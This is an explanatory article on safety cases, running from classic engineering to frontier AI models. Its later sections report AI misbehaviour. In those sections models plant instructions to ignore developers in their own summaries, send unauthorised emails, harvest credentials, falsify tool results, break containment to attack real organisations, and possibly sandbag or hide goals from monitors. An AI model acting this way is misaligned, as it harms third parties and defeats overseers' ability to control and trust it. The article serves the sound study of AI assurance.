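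Teams have applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, but it was designed mainly for conventional classifiers and detectors, not for large language models.

### Defeaters

The two limits in SMIRK's published results are defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a recording in which the detector misses a person carrying an umbrella. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim has less support than it seemed to, though the claim may still be true. An example is the discovery that all 3,000 test encounters took place in one city during one summer.

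In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby introduced a method centered on the search for defeaters. The method requires belief in the top claim to be indefeasible, meaning that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Reviewers deliberately look for defeaters and may build a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. The team must then answer each defeater, change the system, or openly accept the doubt as a small remaining risk. The finished case records the defeaters and the responses.

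The method also requires most steps to be deductive, like the top step of the pedestrian case. If a deductive argument reaches a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false, so reviewers can look for the error in the premises. The inductive steps are mainly at the bottom of the tree, where evidence supports the smallest claims.

No one can be certain of having found every defeater, especially in a learned component whose workings nobody understands. In practice, indefeasibility sets a standard for how hard people must look for defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies doubts collected from published cases, which could help reviewers, although this has not yet been tested. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out another gap: Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to decide how strong the evidence must be.

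### Adding up the doubts

A case can fail through many small doubts even if none of them seems serious. Suppose a top claim needs ten subclaims to be true, and the team is 95 percent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent.

Reaching 95 percent for the whole set would take about 99.5 percent confidence in each subclaim.

The doubts are rarely independent. The probability that all ten subclaims are true could be as high as 95 percent if one mistake would make them all false together, or as low as 50 percent if no two could be false at the same time. The team may not know enough about how the doubts are related to tell where in that range the probability falls.

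The product also depends on how the team divides its argument. Replacing the ten subclaims with one vague claim at 95 percent raises the result from 60 to 95 percent without making the system any safer. This rewards teams for leaving out detail. A hazard that nobody noticed doesn't lower the result, because no subclaim covers it.

A subclaim can be false by a small or a large margin, so a 40 percent chance that some subclaim is false isn't a 40 percent chance of an accident. If the detector in the pedestrian case misses 1.1 pedestrians per 1,000 instead of 1, claim 1 is false, but the car is nearly as safe as the team believed. Claim 1 is also false if the detector misses 100 per 1,000, and then the car is dangerous.

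*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) reviews several more sophisticated methods. Bayesian methods update probabilities as evidence arrives. Dempster-Shafer methods separate disbelief from ignorance, so an assessor can assign 80 percent to belief in a claim, 5 percent to disbelief and 15 percent to neither. Baconian methods count how many of the identified doubts the team has eliminated, for example seven out of ten. All of these methods need reliable inputs, which usually come from someone's judgement.

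In a 2016 NASA review, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway showed that methods of this kind can give implausible results and concluded that they needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby also think no single number can express confidence in a whole case, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains. Numbers are easier to defend for individual claims about failure rates, where conservative Bayesian inference can combine test results with prior confidence. For the whole case, the ten-subclaim calculation is most useful as a warning that 95 percent confidence in each part may be far too little.

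### Nimrod and the critics

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than thirty years, and they treated the case as paperwork. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the accident as an example of a culture in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

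Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of the approach. Her main objection, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence of safety, whereas in a hazard analysis they look for ways it could cause harm. Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in a review with the same title, called this a "bold statement". The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any form of regulation.

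The argument about bias is much stronger. Hobbs reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that this objection is credible, but they reject the assumption that teams write the case only after finishing the system. In AMLAS, for instance, the team gathers evidence during development, while it can still change the design.

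Other defenders reply that the problem isn't unique to safety cases. In a mailing-list discussion, Ladkin (2014) asked why the same bias didn't badly affect the engineers who approve aircraft designs on behalf of the US aviation regulator, many of whom work for the manufacturers. That reply looks weaker since two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 and a congressional inquiry criticised the regulator for delegating too much oversight to Boeing. Still, those events support the narrower point that people can be biased when they check compliance with rules as well as when they write arguments.

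Experiments can't yet settle the dispute. Habli and colleagues point out that any safety activity could be questioned on whether it works and is worth the cost, and that most such questions remain unanswered. Accidents in critical industries are so rare that comparing similar systems with and without safety cases could take decades. It would be quicker to plant known flaws in a system and compare how many each review method finds. That would test whether a safety case helps people find hazards, although finding a hazard doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it.

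Haddon-Cave recommended reforming safety cases instead of abolishing them. The review proposed making them shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" to remind people that the purpose of a safety case is to manage risk. Together with Assurance 2.0's search for defeaters, these changes address much of Leveson's objection in principle, but they work only if the reviewers are independent and have the time and authority to reject a case.

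### What the standards require

The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) notes that engineers have no generally agreed norms for good safety practice with AI. The main standards therefore describe what a team must argue and leave the team to judge how much evidence is enough.

For cars, ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, as with most errors of a trained network. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements specific to AI. A manufacturer must derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, verify it, monitor it in use, and support the result with an assurance argument.

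UL 4600 is a US standard for self-driving vehicles and similar products, and Koopman led the work on its first version. It requires a safety case, an independent assessment, and measurements to check whether the case's claims still hold once the vehicles are on the road. It also lists many hazards and common mistakes that the case must address, but it doesn't set a number of test miles.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the first usable guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which covered only systems that assist people. A 2024 version extended it to systems that share tasks with people. The guidance calls for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data, the training process and the trained model's behaviour throughout its operating conditions. In November 2025 the agency proposed more detailed specifications based on this work.

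In the UK, nuclear operators must produce safety cases as a condition of their licences. The regulator looks for good development practice and independent checks of software in safety systems, whether conventional or learned. Both are harder to provide for a learned component, because good practice is still unsettled and an independent reviewer can't inspect weights the way they can inspect code.

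The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a UK professional group, publishes guidance for autonomous systems in general. One objective in the guidance is that the system should tolerate inputs inconsistent with its training. SMIRK's guard was an attempt to meet this objective. It rejected all the simple shapes in the tests, but also thousands of pedestrians.

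## Safety cases for frontier AI models

SMIRK had one task, on one kind of road, in daylight. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have no such limits. People use the same model to write software, ask about medical symptoms and run agents that work for hours unsupervised, so its developer can't name the single use and setting that a safety case is supposed to cover.

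Engineers can ask what happens if a brake command comes late, but developers can't list every hazard of a language model, because it can output any text or program. Most developers therefore limit their safety cases to catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that work against the people running them. This makes the work manageable but leaves out ordinary harms, such as giving the wrong medicine dose for a child.

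The model's capabilities also change between versions. Developers learn what a new model can do mainly by testing it after training, and its capabilities change again when someone gives it new tools or runs many copies together. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in fluid mathematics. Tests of a single copy don't establish an upper limit on what such a group can do.

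*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to write safety cases and consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues made a similar argument for the UK's AI Security Institute in *Safety Cases*, which also listed open questions about the method.

### Inability, control and trustworthiness

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into types that most later work has used. The table shows three of them. (In the remaining type, the developer relies on the advice of another AI system that it already has reason to trust.)

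| Argument | What the developer claims | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause the harm | Failures on tasks easier than the harmful one, with the best available prompts and tools | Half-hearted testing, or a model that fails on purpose |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it | Determined attacks on the safeguards, and checks that they run wherever the model does | A gap in coverage, or a better attack than the testers tried |
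| Trustworthiness | The model would not try, although it could | Behaviour in realistic situations, facts about the training, and study of the model's internal workings | A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test |

Testers can show that a safeguard works without showing that it is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026 and downgraded its February assessment of its safeguards.

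Trustworthiness is the hardest claim to support. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents of misbehaviour by its own models, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore its developers' messages into summaries that it would read later. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "responsibly scale at maximum speed". (Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.)

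Developers usually combine the three arguments, so that harm requires all of them to fail. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.1 percent. But all three draw on tests of the same model. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the model can recognise tests and uses this to hide its abilities, hold back its best attacks on the safeguards and behave well. The chance that all three arguments fail is then at least 2 percent, twenty times the first figure. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) concerns models like this, which conceal their abilities and aims while pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

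### Why inability arguments stop working

An inability argument infers that a model can't do a harmful task from its failure at an easier one. For example, a model that can't break into a small practice network presumably can't break into a well-defended one. The failure supports the argument only if testers tried hard to make the model succeed. If the model does succeed, it may still be unable to do the harder task, but the developer has no inability argument until someone finds a harder test that the model fails. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, and the remaining ones increasingly resemble the harmful task.

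Anthropic has already had difficulty judging whether a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, quotes a commitment to write such reports for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". The company would instead argue that each model was safe even if it had crossed the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

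OpenAI faced the shift from inability arguments to control arguments in the case of cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, after its Astra model came close to the framework's critical threshold. OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 percent. This is part of the extra burden of relying on control, since an incapable model needs no such monitoring.

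### The case for Claude Opus 4.6, claim by claim

Anthropic's February report covers sabotage, which it defines as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant a weakness in code or distort the results of safety research. The report excludes harm that people intend. Its top-level claim is that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is "very low but not negligible". The claim does not include a numerical estimate.

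Anthropic supports this with four claims and a description of its safeguards. The central concept in the claims is "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that the model would pursue consistently across many situations while trying to hide them.

| Claim | Type | Tests and observations | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce such goals | Trustworthiness | Earlier models gave no warning signs in wide use; researchers found such goals hard to create deliberately | Claude Opus 4.6 is similar enough to those models |
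| 2. An assessment found no such goals | Trustworthiness | Simulated scenarios, records of real use, outside testing, some study of the model's internals | The scenarios resemble the situations that matter |
| 3. The model could not have hidden such goals from the assessment | Inability | Tests of secret side tasks; audits of models that researchers had deliberately misaligned | Results from weaker models and simpler tests carry over |
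| 4. The model can't plan secretly enough, or far enough ahead, to get past the safeguards | Inability | Tests of reasoning without written steps and of long software tasks | The model did not underperform on purpose |
| Safeguards would manage the remaining risk | Control | Monitoring of coding sessions, code changes and security | The monitoring covers enough of the model's use |

None of these claims rests on a proof. A proof would need a definition of a dangerous goal in terms of the model's weights or outputs, and nobody has one. Anthropic relies instead on many kinds of evidence that point the same way. It compares this to judging people, since neuroscience can't yet rule out that a person is being deceptive either.

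The first claim applies the record of earlier models to a new one, much as an operator of driverless cars applies the record of earlier software. Anthropic warns that this argument works only if a predecessor had similar training and was not much less capable. It also argues that its training tasks are too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. To check this, researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 score every training environment from 0 to 100 for the danger of rewarding power-seeking. No score exceeded 18, though the scoring failed to run for a small minority of environments. Anthropic admits that it has no precise definition of the narrowness it was trying to measure. The scoring model is also closely related to the model under review, so the two may well share blind spots.

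The assessment behind the second claim found misbehaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without authorisation to finish a task, collected login credentials aggressively, and falsified the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic attributed most of these problems to overeagerness to complete assigned work, and judged that such failures were unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. It also assumed that rare misbehaviour might remain in situations it hadn't tested. The evidence is extensive, but it covers only the model's behaviour in the tested scenarios. Inferring from that behaviour that the model has no hidden goals depends on the third claim.

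Anthropic supports that claim with a test called SHADE-Arena, in which testers instruct a model to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 percent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. At that rate, a model that routinely attempted sabotage would soon be caught, since it would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of succeeding five times in a row. But a model that waited for one good opportunity would have nearly a one in five chance of success. Anthropic ran another test, Subversion Strategy, to study models that misbehave so rarely that testing misses it, but had no confidence in the result because it had failed to bring out the model's full ability at the task. The evidence is therefore weakest for rare sabotage.

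The audit results are similar. An automated auditor identified the odd behaviour in 7 of 10 models that researchers had instructed to misbehave in various ways, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 35 to 93 percent. One of the three models it missed quietly did poor research, which is one of the risks the report covers. In other exercises, auditors caught all four subtly misaligned models and all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. All of these models were weaker than Claude Opus 4.6.

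The third and fourth claims both rely on the text in which the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic has little confidence that this text is complete. It claims only that a complicated plan would leave traces there, because such a plan needs many steps and the model can take only limited steps without writing them down. Researchers tested for a hidden code in the text by replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it did not need any information carried by the exact wording. Extending this result from mathematics to sabotage is again a judgement, though a reasonable one.

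Anthropic has raised its risk estimates since its February 2026 report. It had called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible" in 2025 and again in that report. In April, in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, it called the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised its broad estimate to "low", citing a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

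### An isolated test that was not isolated

Cybersecurity tests measure how well a model can break into computers. Developers run them without the safeguards that come with released models, because those safeguards would hide the ability they want to measure. The argument that such a test is safe is that the model can reach only practice targets, so it can't harm anyone outside, whatever it does.

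Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which the premise that the model had no internet access was false. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by an outside partner had connected it to the open internet. In each case a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The argument was deductively valid, but it rested on an empirical premise that nobody had verified.

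Other layers of protection might have limited the damage, but they also depended on the assumption that the test was isolated. Because of that assumption, the safeguards were off, and staff had little reason to search the records for attacks on outsiders. The model also had less reason to hold back, because its instructions described the targets as simulated. In the terms used earlier for a two-channel system, the misconfiguration was a common cause that disabled several protections at once.

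Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents both to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In one case, according to Anthropic's account as quoted in a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the model Mythos 5 correctly worked out that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The belief that it was in a test made harmful behaviour easier to justify, whereas developers usually worry that such a belief will make a model behave better.

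Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The earliest incident it initially found was from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. In August, it found one from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This incident had happened before Anthropic published its February report on that model. The incident weakens the judgement that overeagerness was unlikely to matter much, and it shows that Anthropic's knowledge of the model's past behaviour was incomplete. It doesn't refute the claim about hidden goals, because the model was pursuing the task it had been given.

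The search for further incidents shows how hard it is to establish that something did not happen. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, but its method missed a set that included the January case. It then scanned about 481 million. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but finding four known cases again is a weak check on the scan, because a scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time.

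Checking before each test that a request to an outside address fails would probably have exposed this kind of misconfiguration. A second barrier under someone else's control might have exposed it too. A formal proof of the isolating software would have helped only if its specification covered the network settings, since correct software can still apply the wrong settings. Better isolation can't prevent every incident of this kind. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took a series of unauthorised actions.

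### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI disclosed a different kind of failure in July. Models in its test environment got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised part of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were in a research setting, so a safety case written only for public release would not have covered them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and says that the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

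Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarises what the guidelines ask for. The documentation covers three technical layers:

- Training: staff and software look for flawed tasks that a model could exploit for a high score, and for signs that it recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.
- Containment: several barriers separate the model from other systems, testers keep attacking them, and nobody can alter the records of what agents did.
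- Monitoring: the monitors should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, and if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to this report. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. If a later discovery, such as a new security flaw, undermines the case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

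The dissenting report closely resembles the search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0, and the pause means the company has to keep the case true after filing it. Auditors are also supposed to get enough access to check the claims. However, the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. The guidelines specify who must be satisfied more clearly than how strong the evidence must be.

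### From training to release

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards over a model's whole life. The company relies on four layers: the model's alignment, limits on what it can reach, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the relative importance of these layers changes at each stage, and a model has to pass a safety review to move to the next stage.

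During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. Once staff use a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so isolation protects much less. OpenAI then relies on alignment tests, filters and monitoring. Public release brings far more users, some of them hostile, so the company adds more tests, outside evaluation of its most capable models, and investigations of suspicious accounts.

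In safety-case terms, OpenAI's argument relies on control while the model is in research, and more on trustworthiness as the model gains access to the outside world. This order makes sense because evidence about a model's behaviour accumulates as people use it. But it also means that the argument relies more on trustworthiness, its least certain part, as the possible harm grows.

On September 20, an agent in training at OpenAI found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate 3 minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers. It also has a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time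 people need to notice a problem and decide to act.

### Outside assessment

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments. The first was a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which METR read in unredacted drafts (METR, 2025). In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but that further analysis would have improved some parts.

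A later review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field, based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the intermediate danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

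METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests and the absence of any public report of such automation also suggested that the model wasn't capable enough. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its argument was inadequate. Reviewers who checked only the conclusion would have missed this, and the same flaws in the argument could have led to a wrong conclusion next time.

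The reviewers of the 2025 pilot had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and their methods would not have caught a company that set out to mislead them. Anthropic also has considerable control over when reviews happen. Since April 2026, it has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors, to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the trust did not request a review of the August report, which was the first to raise the estimate to "low". Anthropic has said that METR will independently review the cybersecurity incidents.

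### What the law requires

No developer needs a regulator to approve a safety case before it trains or releases a frontier model, whereas a British nuclear operator needs a safety case to keep its licence. The laws closest to such a requirement are in California and the European Union.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the news site TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework describes a company's method, but a developer making a safety case would have to argue that a particular model is safe enough.

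The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Its code of practice, which companies may follow to show compliance, asks for a report on each such model. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This is close to a safety case, but the provider doesn't need a regulator to accept it before releasing the model. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to reconsider the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

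OpenAI (2026) wrote that framework to match its safety practices to both laws. The framework covers models that only staff use less broadly than released ones. It applies to these internal models "in some cases", for risks that come from getting around human oversight. In a separate statement, OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements and supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

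### The critique from safety engineering

Safety engineers recognise the term "safety case" in frontier AI research, but not always the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that research on frontier safety cases has drifted from the practice it borrows from. Habli was also among the researchers who defended safety cases against Leveson's objections.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that much of the frontier literature covers only the decision to deploy a finished model. Engineers start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired, and the hazards they find change the design. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A developer worried about biological weapons could, for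 example, change the training data instead of waiting to test what the model has learned from it.

Feakins and colleagues also find errors of method. One published template for an inability case gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but omits the argument that should connect the evidence to the claim. Other proposals would turn safety cases into fixed standards, although the method is meant to fit the argument to the system. Still others would require separate cases for stages such as pretraining, which could hide how decisions at one stage affect another. Feakins and colleagues also think a sound organisation matters more as models become more capable and harder to understand, whereas some researchers suggest that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems.

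This critique is more accurate about the templates than about the latest company documents, since Anthropic's first claim concerns how it trains its models and OpenAI's September guidelines apply before training continues. But the point about timing still matters. Anthropic doesn't plan to release the model it calls "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than its Mythos models. A safety case that began with the decision to release would never cover Model 2, even though a model can do harm inside the company that built it.

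In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, say too little about which risks are tolerable, and lack theories that would justify extending test results to new behaviour. They add that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday methods don't scale up to provide it. The 2026 incidents support the warning about boundaries, because the fault lay in a partner's test environment, outside the model that everyone was studying. The verdicts "very low" and "low" support the warning about tolerable risk, because without a number or a stated limit, nobody can tell how far the risk would have to rise before Anthropic had to stop.

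The companies' main defence is that the science isn't ready. OpenAI points to abilities that emerge unpredictably, and Anthropic says it can't yet read a model's intentions from its internal states. These difficulties are real and explain why their safety arguments depend so heavily on judgement, but they also justify less confidence in the conclusions.

Competition is another reason. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. On November 30 it proposed shared rules under which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each agreed level of capability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify the first level or the evidence needed to pass the check (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).
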